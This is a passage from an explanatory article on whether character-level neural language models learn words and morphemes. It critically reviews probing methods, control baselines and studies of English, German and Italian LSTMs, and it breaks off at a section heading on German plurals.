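# Do Neural Networks Trained on Characters Learn Words and Morphemes?

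## What it would mean for a network to learn words and morphemes

A character-level model is a neural network that reads text one character at a time and learns to predict which character comes next. Its designers give it an alphabet, but no dictionary, no list of endings, and no indication that a space differs in kind from the letter "e". Most large language models instead use subword tokens, which are frequent strings such as "ing" or "tion" that the model treats as single symbols. A character-level model has to assemble "agreement" from nine letters. It is an open question whether, in the process, it forms anything that corresponds to the word, or to "agree" and "-ment", the two smaller pieces that carry its meaning and grammar.

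By 2016 several papers on translation and language modelling had claimed that character-level models learn morphology, the internal structure of words. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, objected that these claims rested more on intuition than on direct evidence, and they examined the inner workings of a small English network. Jeffrey Elman had reported a small experiment on learning word boundaries as early as 1990. The question also matters to linguists. Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, point out that discovering words is one of the main problems a language learner faces, so a simulation that starts with a ready-made vocabulary skips it.

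### Predicting the next character

Write c₁, c₂, …, cₜ for the characters read so far. The network condenses them into a list of numbers, the hidden state hₜ, and computes from it a score s(c) for every character c in the alphabet. The scores are the entries of W hₜ + b, where W and b are weights that training adjusts. A function called softmax then turns scores into probabilities:

p(cₜ₊₁ = c | hₜ) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(c′)), with the sum running over the whole alphabet.

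Suppose the text is "the cat sat" and the network has read as far as "the cat sa". If it gives "t" a probability of 0.5, its error is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. If it gives "t" a probability of only 0.01, the error is about 6.6 bits. Over millions of such steps, training adjusts the weights to reduce this error, and no part of the procedure is defined in terms of words.

The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its characters, and this gives experimenters a way to measure a suffix in a network that outputs single letters. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez compute the probability of "-ion" after "edit" as

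p(ion | edit) = p(i | edit) × p(o | editi) × p(n | editio).

Some characters are much easier to predict than others. After "breakin", a "g" is nearly certain, but "break" may be followed by a space or by the start of "-s", "-ing", "-able", "-fast" or "-down". Any network that predicts well will therefore be less certain of the next character at many boundaries between words or morphemes, whether or not it represents the boundaries themselves.

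The experiments use three kinds of network. A recurrent network computes each hidden state from the current character and the previous hidden state, hₜ = f(cₜ, hₜ₋₁), so everything it retains about the text has to fit into one list of numbers. In the networks of 2018 and 2019, that list had between 256 and 2,048 numbers. Each number is the value of a hidden unit, which researchers can follow through a text. A plain recurrent network rewrites the whole list at every step, and traces of earlier characters tend to fade. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of a stored value is kept and how much new information is added. The network recomputes them at each character. Hahn and Baroni trained both kinds to see where the longer memory mattered. A transformer keeps a separate hidden state for every position at each of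 its layers and computes it largely through attention, a weighted average over the states of other positions. The spelling of a word can therefore remain available at the positions of its letters, and a researcher looking for a word unit has to choose which layer and position to examine.

### Words, stems and endings

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or grammatical function. "Unbreakable" consists of the prefix "un-", the stem "break" and the suffix "-able". Inflection produces forms of the same word, as in "breaks" or "likes". Derivation makes a new word, often of a different word class, as when the verb "consider" becomes the adjective "considerable".

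Real morphology is less tidy. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used reference segmentations that divide "included" into in+clud+ed, though few English speakers could say what "clud" means. The German plural *Äpfel* ("apples") differs from *Apfel* only in its vowel, so no boundary separates the plural marking from the stem.

The word is even harder to define. Spaces don't settle the question, because they follow writing conventions that differ between languages. "Apple tree" has a space in English, while the German equivalent, *Apfelbaum*, does not. Hahn and Baroni cite Haspelmath (2011), who argues that no definition of the word is valid across languages. They also cite Dixon and Aikhenvald (2002) on languages with rich morphology, and Bickel and Zúñiga (2017) on polysynthetic languages, in which one word can express what takes a sentence in English. Schiering and colleagues (2010) raised related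 doubts about the prosodic word, the unit that stress and rhythm are supposed to mark. Adult speakers also probably store units of many sizes, both smaller and larger than a conventional word.

Experimenters can still score a network against spaces or a linguist's segmentation, but an error is then a departure from a disputed standard, as when the network treats "of the" as one chunk. Hahn and Baroni chose English, German and Italian partly because spelling gives these languages a fairly clear notion of the word.

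### Three claims about "breaked"

When Kementchedjhieva and Lopez sampled text from their network, it produced "breaked", a nonce (invented) word that appeared neither in the training text nor in the dictionaries they checked. It looks like a mistake by someone who knows that English verbs take "-ed" and has not learned that "break" is an exception. But saying that the network "has" the morpheme "-ed" could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

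The claim that a network has learned a morpheme could be about its behaviour, for example that it treats "-ed" as an ending that attaches to verbs. One well-formed invented word is weak evidence for this, since the same network also produced "mindt" and "ouctromor". An experimenter has to show that, across many invented verbs and nouns, the network gives "-ed" a higher probability after the verbs. The words must be invented because a network may have memorised that "walk" often comes before "ed".

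The claim that a network learns words and morphemes could mean that they can be decoded from its hidden states. An observer could tell from the hidden state after "break" that a morpheme has just ended, and from the hidden state after "breaked" that the word is in the past tense. The evidence is a classifier that recovers these facts more accurately from the hidden states than it could from the letters alone.

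The claim that a network learns words and morphemes could also mean that it uses information about them to make its predictions. To test this, researchers can change the part of the hidden state that marks the boundary after "break" and check whether the probabilities of "-ed", "-ing" and "-s" change.

Decoding information from a network's hidden state does not show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, notes that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared decoding with behaviour across 32 language models and found that how accurately syntax can be read from a model's states does not explain how well the model does on targeted tests of syntax. The title of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image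 networks that count, indicates that a network might also rely on information that a simple classifier cannot find.

### How a probe works

A probe is the small classifier that decoding calls for. To build one for boundaries, the experimenter freezes the weights of the trained network, runs text through it and stores the hidden state after every character, each with a label: 1 if a morpheme ends there, 0 if not. A linear probe then learns one weight per hidden unit, collected in a list w, and a constant a, and estimates

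p(boundary after cₜ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hₜ + a))).

Only w and a change during this training. Afterwards the experimenter checks the estimates on positions that the probe has not seen.

Hahn and Baroni tested whether their network distinguished nouns from verbs, and controlled for what spelling alone could reveal. They fed the network a German or Italian word letter by letter and took the hidden state after the last letter as its representation of the word. They trained a probe on ten nouns and ten verbs, had it classify the rest of a set of 1,000 words, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits. Because endings often reveal a word's class, they used only German words ending in "-en" (*Westen*, "west"; *stehen*, "to stand") and Italian words ending in "-re". Other letter patterns might still have distinguished nouns from verbs, so they ran the same probe on an autoencoder,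 a network trained only to reproduce words in isolation. Its hidden states reflect spelling but contain no information about the sentences in which a word occurs. The evidence for the language model is therefore its margin over the autoencoder.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is itself trained, so given enough examples it may learn the answers instead of reading them from the network. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which a probe can label "walk" a verb by memorising the label that goes with the numbers representing "walk", without using any information about syntax.

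Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They assigned each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict these labels. Because the labels have no linguistic content, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

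They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 45 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real labels right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more complex probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, was about as accurate on the real labels (97.3 percent) but also got 92.8 percent of the random ones right, which reduced its selectivity to 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely lowered its accuracy and raised its selectivity to 16.6. The ranking of ELMo's first two layers also depended on the measure. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2 percent against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). An equivalent control for boundaries would assign each word an arbitrary false boundary, such as "brea|king", and test whether the probe learned the false boundaries as easily as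 the true ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them. The table returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. It makes errors only on new words, so its error rate is the share of new words multiplied by how often the most common label is wrong for them. If 5 percent of the test words are new and the most common label is wrong for 85 percent of those, the table's error rate is 4.25 percent and its accuracy is 95.75 percent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes took their input from a network with random weights, so control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from the network's states.

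These objections suggest that selectivity does not measure the probe alone, but the worry that a probe may memorise labels remains. A more direct remedy is to test the probe only on words absent from its training, so that memorised labels do not help. This test is still too weak for morphemes, because a new word can have a familiar ending. A probe that has seen "walked" and "jumped" may classify "breaked" correctly by recognising "ed".

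### When the probe reads only the letters

This creates a second way for a probe to mislead. A hidden state nearly always contains some record of the most recent characters, and many properties of words follow from those characters or correlate with them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, an October 2026 study, describes the general problem: a probe that seems to read a computed value may be reading the inputs that determine it.

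Networks with random weights have learned nothing, but they still mix recent characters into their hidden states. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect reports of probing and other methods producing plausible-looking explanations for such networks. (The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which standard statistics found activity that tracked human emotions.) *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) gives an example. In base 8, the remainder of a number after division by 2, 4 or 8 depends only on its last digit. Probes recovered these remainders perfectly both from a network with random weights and from the raw digits without a network. The paper concludes that a decoding result on such tasks must be compared with both baselines before it can count as evidence of learning.

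Kabir Singh Grewal's *Decodability is not computation* (BlackboxNLP 2026) raises the same concern. According to *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026), Grewal found that on arithmetic, a baseline with access only to the input can nearly match a probe on the hidden states. If so, the probe's success is weak evidence that the network worked anything out, because the probe could have done the arithmetic itself from a copy of the digits.

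Datta and colleagues (2026), who studied how language models count characters, left out control tasks, arguing that the way they built their dataset already prevented memorising. Acharya and colleagues do not rely on that argument, and their results support their caution. They trained probes to predict, from the hidden states of 16 language models, how often a given letter occurs in a word. Their baseline was the best of several predictors that used only simple facts about the word and the letter. The probe beat this baseline in only 2 of the 16 models. Word length alone predicted the count 43.9 percent of the time, against 31.1 percent for always guessing the most common answer, because words in which a letter occurs three times tend to be long. After they balanced word lengths, the identity of the letter still predicted the count 46 percent of the time (about half of the questions with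 three occurrences were about "e"), and the number of repeated letters predicted it 59 percent of the time. Once they had removed these shortcuts as well, the probe beat the baseline in 14 models.

So the apparent failure came from a badly built test. A bad test can just as easily make a network seem to have learned more than it has. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe separated kinds of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, but fell to chance when the analysis removed the effects of the question's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Morpheme boundaries are also correlated with many other features. For example, they tend to come several letters into a word and after certain letters more than others. To deal with correlated features, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction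 of inference by reconstructing the hidden states from candidate features.

### Intervening in the network

Even a probe that survives all these controls establishes only that the information is there. To show use, one has to change something. Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called amnesic probing, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises: find the direction from which a linear probe reads the property, remove it from the hidden states, and measure how much the network's performance changes. For a single direction w, removal replaces each hidden state h by

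h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w,

after which w·h′ is zero for every input and that particular probe has nothing left to read.

In the case of "breaked", the experimenter would remove the boundary direction after "break" and recompute the probability of "-ed". No change would suggest that the network did not need that direction for this prediction, though a second copy of the information might survive elsewhere. A fall could mean that the network used the direction, but almost any damage to a hidden state makes predictions worse, so experimenters usually compare the result with the effect of random directions. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* used twenty random directions when it tried to steer a model along the direction its probe had found, and the effect of the probe's direction was not significantly different from theirs (p = 0.286).

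An intervention guided by a probe is also subject to the probe's confounds. If the direction for "a morpheme ends here" is partly a direction for "the last letter was k", removing it will change the next prediction for reasons unrelated to morphemes. The result would be persuasive if removing the direction made suffixes less likely after many different stems but left the letters inside words as predictable as before. Attribution, which calculates how much each input character contributed to an output, provides related evidence without altering the network, but it does not show what the network computed between the input and the output.

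### The rival explanation

Every result in this field faces the same alternative account, on which the network has learned the statistics of short letter sequences and no morphemes at all. An n-gram model makes the alternative concrete. It has no learned internal states. It looks at the last k characters and counts:

p(c | last k characters) = (times those k characters came before c) / (times those k characters occurred).

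Such a model can produce "breaked" even with k = 2. In English text, "e" follows "br" in "bread", "a" follows "re" in "read", "k" follows "ea" in "speak", "e" follows "ak" in "make", "d" follows "ke" in "liked", and a space follows "ed" in thousands of words. The result looks like a child's overregularised past tense, but on its own it is almost no evidence that the model has learned a rule.

Better evidence comes from cases where the last few letters are the same but the right continuation differs, as with the nonce word "blick" in "they blick" and "the blick". A model that uses only the last five characters has the same input, "blick", in both cases and must give "-ed" the same probability. A longer window does not help a model that relies on counts, because neither phrase occurred in training. If a network gives "-ed" a clearly higher probability after "they blick", it has retained information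 from before "blick" that short sequences do not supply.

A network could use both a loose expectation set up by "they" and a separate preference for "e" after "ck" without ever joining them into a past-tense suffix. The distinction between such statistics and a morpheme is not sharp, because everything a network learns from text comes from statistics of some kind. But a morpheme keeps its identity when its spelling changes. Hahn and Baroni tested for this property by training a probe on German plurals in "-n", "-s" and "-e" and then trying it on plurals formed with "-r" or a change of vowel, where the endings in the training words were no guide. The converse test keeps the letters the same and varies their function. For example, "ed" is a suffix in "breaked" but not in "hundred", and a network that has the morpheme should respond differently to the two even where the letters just before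 them are alike.

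## An English network trained on text with spaces

The network that produced "breaked" was small even for 2018. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used a design that Andrej Karpathy had described in a 2015 blog post, with a single LSTM layer of 256 hidden units. They took the first 7 million characters of the English Wikipedia and held back a tenth of them from training. The text kept its spaces, so the network had to learn when to predict a space, which is a very common character.

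They then generated text from the network by sampling each character from its predicted probabilities. About one word in twenty was in neither the training text nor a dictionary. "Complessed" and "fatities" look like regular inflected forms of stems that don't exist. "Indicatement", like "breaked", adds a real suffix to a real verb where English uses another form. "Therapie" and "applie" look like "therapies" and "applies" with the "-s" removed but the "y" not restored.

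The paper treats these words as signs that the network applies English morphology productively, and as a reason to look further. The words are weak evidence, because a model based on counts of short letter sequences could produce them as easily as it could produce "breaked". "Indicate" and "statement" share the letters "ate", so a model that looks only at the last three letters could start with "indicate" and continue with the end of "statement", producing "indicatement". "Therapie" may be "therapies" with a space one letter early.

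### The word unit

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez fed the training text back into the network and noted the five positions where each hidden unit's value was largest in magnitude. About 40 of the 256 units had a pattern a person could recognise. One peaked at closing punctuation, mostly after dates. Another peaked after word beginnings such as "concentra", "recrea" and "introdu", which usually continue with "-tion" or "-ction".

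They called a third unit the word unit. Four of the five positions where it activated most strongly were the last letters of "predictions", "relativism", "contributions" and "connections". In the fragment "its daily paper) grew accordingly", its value often peaked at the end of a word, but it also peaked after the "it" in "its" and the "according" in "accordingly".

The authors concluded that the unit more plausibly marks the end of a familiar string, which either a space or a suffix may follow, than simply helps predict the next space. A unit that only helped predict spaces would also peak at the ends of words, and at "according", since a space often follows it. But this unit did not peak at the bracket in "paper)", although a space nearly always follows a closing bracket. Across the whole training set, the correlation between the unit's value and the probability that the network gave to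 a following space was only 0.08, so a straight-line relation between the two would account for less than 1 percent of the variation in either.

The low correlation counts against a simple space detector, but it also casts doubt on the paper's own interpretation. Most words are followed by a space, and a reasonably good network gives the space a high probability at many word ends. A unit that peaked reliably at word ends should therefore correlate with that probability to some degree, even if its function were not to predict spaces. The correlation of 0.08 suggests that the unit misses many word ends, peaks in many other places, or is related to word ends in a way that a linear correlation does not capture. The paper gives no matching correlation with actual word ends or morpheme boundaries, which would have helped show whether the unit tracks them. The remaining evidence is a handful of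 contexts and one plotted fragment. A year later, Hahn and Baroni gave a better answer to the space objection when they found boundary-tracking units in networks trained on text without spaces.

### Reading morpheme boundaries from the hidden states

For a more systematic test, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez froze the network and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict whether each character ended a morpheme. They had reference segmentations for 2,275 words and trained the probe on 90 percent of them. Because a hidden state depends on the preceding text, they took up to 15 occurrences of each word in Wikipedia and gave the network the 15 words before each occurrence, followed by the word itself.

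The probe's F1 on boundaries inside words was 53.3. A dedicated segmentation system by Ruokolainen and colleagues (2013) had reached 86.5, but that system could use the whole word. The probe had to mark the boundary in "drinking" after the "k", before "ing" was available.

| Type of boundary | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a word, where a word could have ended | drink+ing | 76.6 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
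| Inside a word, where no word could have ended | intens+ify | 23.1 | 34.2 | 27.6 |
| At the actual end of a word | drinking | 98.5 | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The authors inferred from this that the network learns morpheme boundaries mainly by extrapolating from word boundaries. "Agree" is often followed by a space in the network's training text, so the network also represents a possible ending after "agree" in "agreement". "Dis" never appears there as a separate word, so the network can't extrapolate a boundary after it in "dislike". The probe's mistakes fit this explanation. It split "antenna" into "ant" and "enna", although "ant" was not among the morphemes in the probe's own training data, so the information that "ant" can be a unit probably came from the network. As an exception, the probe correctly divided "acquisition" even though "acquisit" is not a word. The authors attributed this to the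 high frequency of "-ion", which also follows complete words in the network's training text, as in "action".

Context seemed to matter too. The probe found no boundary after the "in" of "intensely" when the preceding text was "the Himalayan regions of", where the preposition "in" would be ungrammatical. It marked one after the "in" of "included" when the preceding text was "the English term propaganda", where the preposition could follow. The authors also attribute the high score at actual word ends to context, which they think the network uses to distinguish places where a word ends from places where one only could. Recall is the better measure for that comparison, since every word-final position counts as a boundary by definition. The probe marked 84.4 percent of real word ends, against 62.6 percent of the boundaries inside words where a word could have ended.

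The gap between 68.9 and 27.6 is harder to interpret than it looks. F1 depends on how common boundaries are. If a share b of the positions are boundaries, a probe that marks every position has precision b and recall 1, which gives

F1 = 2b / (1 + b).

That is 66.7 percent if half the positions are boundaries and 18.2 percent if a tenth are. Boundaries are presumably more common where a word could end, but the paper does not report how common. Recall is less affected by this problem, and it also differs, at 62.6 against 34.2. But boundaries such as the one in "dislike" are hard for anything that reads from left to right, because "dis" might be the start of "distance" or "dish". The paper does not report results for the same probe trained on the letters alone, or on a network with random weights, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from the words themselves. It also has no control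 task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed only in 2019. The lack of one matters because the probe was an LSTM with its own memory, so it had more scope to learn the task than the linear probes that proved more selective in Hewitt and Liang's tests.

The extrapolation from word ends to morpheme boundaries may also happen in the probe rather than in the network. If the hidden states contained only the information that a word could end here, a probe trained on about two thousand segmented words could learn that this is a good clue to morpheme boundaries, and the scores would be much the same. The results therefore support the claim that the hidden states contain information about word ends better than they support the claim that the network treats "agree" as a unit inside "agreement". The second claim needs evidence from the network's own predictions.

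### Nineteen suffixes on invented stems

English suffixes attach only to certain kinds of words. The suffix "-ment" goes on verbs, as in "containment", and "-hood" goes on nouns, as in "nationhood". Linguists call these limits selectional restrictions. If the network has learned them, it should give "-ment" a higher probability after a verb than after a noun or an adjective.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez scored each suffix by multiplying the probabilities of its letters. If the letters of "-ion" had probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.95 after "edit", for example, p(ion | edit) would be 0.076. Most of the uncertainty is in the first letter, because few continuations remain once the network has read "editi". Each letter's probability also depends on the text before the stem, which the network had already read. The researchers averaged the product over the stems in each class and compared the averages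 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

The invented stems were complete words that the network generated and that were not in an English dictionary. Words that the network gave a very low probability were dropped to exclude accidents of sampling, and words after which it gave a space too low a probability were dropped to exclude fragments such as "experimen". The stems also had to be in lower case and could not already end in a suffix.

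The authors still had to assign each stem a word class, so they built a second probe of the same kind, a part-of-speech tagger that took the hidden states as input and was trained on hand-labelled English. Its accuracy on real words, measured at the last letter of each word, was 87.06 percent. They kept only the invented stems that it labelled with reasonable confidence. The tagger labelled "crystale" and "landlough" as nouns, "underspire" and "restruct" as verbs, and "nucleent" and "orthouble" as adjectives.

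The suffixes came from a survey by the linguist Nigel Fabb (1988), which discusses 43. The authors removed those that attach to more than one part of speech, such as "-ize", leaving nineteen: eight that attach to verbs, eight to nouns and three to adjectives.

Eleven of the nineteen were most probable after the right class of stem:

- after verbs, "-ment", "-ive", "-able" and "-ably"
- after nouns, "-an", "-ic", "-ary", "-hood" and "-less"
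- after adjectives, "-ness" and "-ity"

The suffix "-ment" was more than twice as probable after verbs as after either other class. The paper gives the overall result as "almost 70%" of suffixes, but eleven out of nineteen is 58 percent.

Guessing among the three classes would get about six of the nineteen suffixes right on average. If the suffixes were independent, it would get eleven or more right about 2.4 percent of the time. But they aren't independent, because all nineteen were tested on the same stems in the same network, and "-able" and "-ably" share their first three letters, which largely determine their probability. If those two count as one, the network got ten out of eighteen right, and guessing would do at least that well 4.3 percent of the time. A network in which every suffix was most probable after nouns would score eight, but the eleven successes are spread over all three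 classes, which a bias towards one class could not produce. The result is reasonable evidence that the network's predictions are sensitive to word class, but poor evidence that it has fully learned the restrictions.

The standard of correctness is open to dispute. *Selectional Restrictions in English Suffixation Revisited*, a published reply to Fabb, calls his account empirically and theoretically flawed and attributes the restrictions to the stems instead of the suffixes. One of the eight failures was "-ish", which the experiment classed as a suffix for nouns, although it also attaches to adjectives, as in "greenish".

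### Why "-ion" went with nouns

The network's most instructive failure involved the suffix "-ion", which attaches to verbs, as in "regression", but which the network found most probable after stems labelled as nouns. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez attribute this to frequency. Words in "-ion" occurred 18,945 times in their data, while the same stems without the suffix, in forms such as "populate", "populates" and "populated", occurred an estimated 9,755 times. A stem such as "populat" was therefore usually the start of a noun, and the network's hidden state after reading it may already resemble its state in the middle of a noun.

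The tagger's guesses after each letter are consistent with this. For "renewable", the guess started as noun, changed to verb at "renew" and ended as adjective. For "population", it was noun throughout.

This explanation is plausible for one suffix, but the paper gives no such counts for the seven others that failed ("-ance", "-ant", "-ory", "-ous", "-ate", "-ish" and "-en"). If frequency is the reason, suffixes whose stems seldom occur alone should fail more often. Counts for all nineteen suffixes would have tested this.

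The explanation also reveals a problem with the whole experiment, because the labels on the stems came from a probe on the same network. If "populat" looks like a noun in the hidden states, an invented stem with a similar ending will probably be labeled a noun, and it will also make "-ion" likely. The error may then be partly in the label. Successes could arise in the same way, since whatever in the hidden state makes "-ness" likely may also lead the probe to label the stem an adjective.

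The agreement is still informative because the tagger learned its classes from human annotations of real words, not from suffix probabilities. But the tagger's classes and the suffix probabilities are both read from the same hidden state, and nothing outside the network establishes that "nucleent" is an adjective. Putting the same invented stem in contexts that determine its class, such as "they blick" and "the blick", would avoid this problem.

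The design made the test harder for the network because the stems were complete words that it had generated in running text. A stem labelled as a verb had probably appeared where the sentence needed a verb, and adding "-ment" would put a noun there. The network still favoured "-ment" after verbs, which makes that result somewhat more impressive. The same problem may have contributed to the failures of "-ion" and "-ance".

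Even a clean result would not show what kind of knowledge the network used. "Restruct" resembles "construct", so "-ive" could be likely after it because of "constructive", even if the network had no general category of verbs. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested this alternative in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, using GPT-J, a much larger model that reads subword tokens. They gave it 200 invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked whether it favoured "-ness" or "-ity". They compared its choices with those of two simpler models fitted to the same training text, one that learns rules and one that relies on similarity to stored words.

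For adjectives in "-able" and "-ish", where English is nearly regular, the rule and similarity models matched GPT-J equally well. For adjectives in "-ous", where usage varies, the best similarity model agreed with GPT-J on 70.3 percent of choices and the best rule model on 65.7 percent, a significant difference. For "-ive", the difference (68.8 against 66.2 percent) was not significant. We therefore cannot tell whether a network uses a rule or analogy from its correct choices on regular suffixes, the kind that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez counted. These results do not show how a character-level LSTM works.

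### Grouping hidden states without labels

A second study from the same 2018 workshop used clustering instead of trained probes. In *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018) trained a three-layer LSTM with 512 units per layer on an English translation of *War and Peace*, about 3.2 million characters. They recorded the top layer's hidden state at the spaces and line breaks in the first 250,000 characters, where the network usually has to predict the first letter of a new word. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar states. The algorithm was given no part-of-speech labels and could leave states ungrouped.

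Some of the 70 clusters follow grammar closely. One contained 89.9 percent of the modal verbs that were followed by a space ("will", "could", "might"). It also contained "just", perhaps because that word looks like "must". Another contained only past-tense verbs that report speech, such as "replied" and "exclaimed", and only when they came after the end of a quotation. A cluster for the possessive "'s" excluded the "'s" of "it's". Because the two are spelled the same, the network must have retained something from before the apostrophe to distinguish them.

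Hiebert and colleagues also clustered the activity of the LSTM's output gates, which control how much of each stored value reaches the hidden state. These clusters followed spelling more closely. One consisted almost entirely of nouns ending in "-ion", and another of nouns ending in "-er", including "daughter", "father" and "officer". Of these three, "-er" is a suffix only in "officer", so the cluster reflects a shared ending and word class more than a morpheme.

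The authors chose these examples because they were interesting. They found that 71 percent of clusters contained only one or two different words or depended on the preceding punctuation. A cluster made up entirely of "the" shows that the network's state after "the" is distinctive, but the last three letters alone would be enough to make it so.

They then averaged the hidden states at the spaces following each word, which gave every word a list of 512 numbers, and looked for each word's nearest neighbours. Words that occur once in the novel sometimes had striking neighbours. "Scrutinizingly" was closest to "questioningly". "Deck", which occurs once as a verb, had five verbs as its neighbours: "delve", "dwell", "descry", "deny" and "decide". All five also begin with "d", so spelling clearly contributed. For "food", which occurs 41 times, the neighbours were "foot", "folk", "fool", "fear" and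 "form".

Hiebert and colleagues suggest that the network learned the class of "deck" from a single use. But they trained it for 170 passes through the text and took the hidden states from that same text, so it had probably processed the one sentence with "deck" 170 times. They left for future work whether it could also infer the class of a word that wasn't in its training text.

### One network, and no intervention

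Kementchedjhieva and Lopez acknowledged that they had studied only one network. They said they were lucky to have found such an interpretable one and that the reliability of the word unit still needed checking. They cited *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* (Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that a different random starting point can change how a network divides up its input.

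Kádár and colleagues tried to reproduce a character-level network with boundary detectors built into its layers. The network's original developers had published examples of it splitting text at word boundaries, but Kádár and colleagues could not reproduce those segmentations. They also found that changing the slope of the function that determines whether there is a boundary altered the segmentation a great deal but left prediction performance unchanged at 1.27 bits per character. With one slope, the lower layer marked 4.67 times as many boundaries as the upper layer, and with the other only 1.48 times as many.

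More recent evidence on individual units comes from transformers that read subword tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five separately trained copies of a small language model and looked for units whose values rose and fell together across copies. Fewer than 6 percent met the main criterion, but disabling them damaged the predictions far more than disabling all the others. A unit for word ends might therefore be particular to one training run, as most units are, or belong to the important minority that recur. Hahn and Baroni's boundary units suggest that such units recur, at least in LSTMs. None of the work described here checks the suffix results in a comparable way on other character-level networks.

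The other large gap is that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez never altered the word unit to see how the network's behaviour would change, though the technique was already available. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) had trained a byte-level LSTM on Amazon reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote mostly positive reviews when they held that unit's value at 1 and mostly negative ones when they held it at −1.

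A unit can have that effect even when other units store the same information. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the sentiment unit from a classifier's features, and accuracy on a set of film reviews barely changed, from 91.76 to 91.87 percent. A classifier that used a hundred randomly chosen units usually did better than one that used only the sentiment unit.

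*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) is a closer model for the missing experiment. It examined how a word-level network chose between singular and plural verbs, disabling one unit at a time. Two units mattered exceptionally, and disabling either one reduced performance to about chance on hard sentences, where a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb. The equivalent test for the word unit would be to hold its value down after "break" and "agree" and see whether suffixes and spaces become less probable there.

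## German, Italian and English networks trained on text without spaces

In a network that has to predict spaces, a unit whose activation peaks at the ends of words may only help predict the next space. Hahn and Baroni (2019) removed that possibility by deleting every space from the training text. Their networks read strings such as "thecatsatonthemat" and predicted the next letter. They kept the punctuation because they considered it similar in function to intonation and pauses in speech.

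### Three Wikipedias and a word-level rival

Hahn and Baroni trained their networks on all of Wikipedia in each language, in lower case. This came to about 2,333 million words of English, 819 million of German and 463 million of Italian, far more text than the 7 million characters Kementchedjhieva and Lopez had used. For each language, Hahn and Baroni trained an LSTM with 1,024 hidden units per layer and a plain recurrent network with 2,048. They stopped all training after 72 hours. The plain networks may have been further from their best performance than the LSTMs by then, so their shorter memory may not be the only reason they scored lower.

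The English LSTM had an average error of 1.62 bits per character. The same design trained with spaces had an error of 1.32, but much of the difference arises because spaces are easy to predict and lower the average. Per word, the text without spaces was only slightly harder to predict. If an English word has five letters on average, the error is 8.1 bits per word without spaces (5 × 1.62) and 7.9 with them (6 × 1.32, counting the space).

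For comparison, the authors also trained a word-level model, an LSTM that reads and predicts whole words from a list of the 50,000 most frequent ones. Because the list leaves out rarer words, the authors report two scores, one for known words only and one that includes a random guess for every unknown word.

### Nouns and verbs with the same ending

The noun and verb probe described earlier learned from 20 words that all shared an ending. With the LSTM's hidden states, it classified 89.0 percent of the remaining German words and 95.0 percent of the remaining Italian words correctly. It reached 82.0 and 91.9 percent with the plain recurrent network, and 65.1 and 82.8 percent with the autoencoder, which had processed words only in isolation. The probe made 68 percent fewer errors with the LSTM's states than with the autoencoder's in German, and 71 percent fewer in Italian. The gap in percentage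 points was smaller in Italian because the autoencoder left less room for improvement there.

The word-level model did better on the words in its vocabulary (97.4 percent in German and 96.0 percent in Italian), but 92.3 percent of the German test words and 69.4 percent of the Italian ones were not in it. Unlike a character-level model, which can process any spelling, it needed random guesses for those words, which lowered its scores to 53.5 and 62.5 percent.

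The LSTM read each word without a sentence around it, so anything its hidden state contained beyond the spelling came from training. This is good evidence that the network had stored something about how particular strings are used in sentences. All 1,000 words came from the training text, so the result is not evidence about new words. Results might have been worse for an invented German noun in "-en".

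The autoencoder is also an imperfect control. A probe trained on 20 words can find only the most accessible information, and a letter pattern typical of verbs might be easier to read from a network that predicts text than from one that copies words. A language model trained on the same words in scrambled order would have been a better control. Still, accessibility probably doesn't explain all of the 24-point difference in German.

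### A plural without a fixed ending

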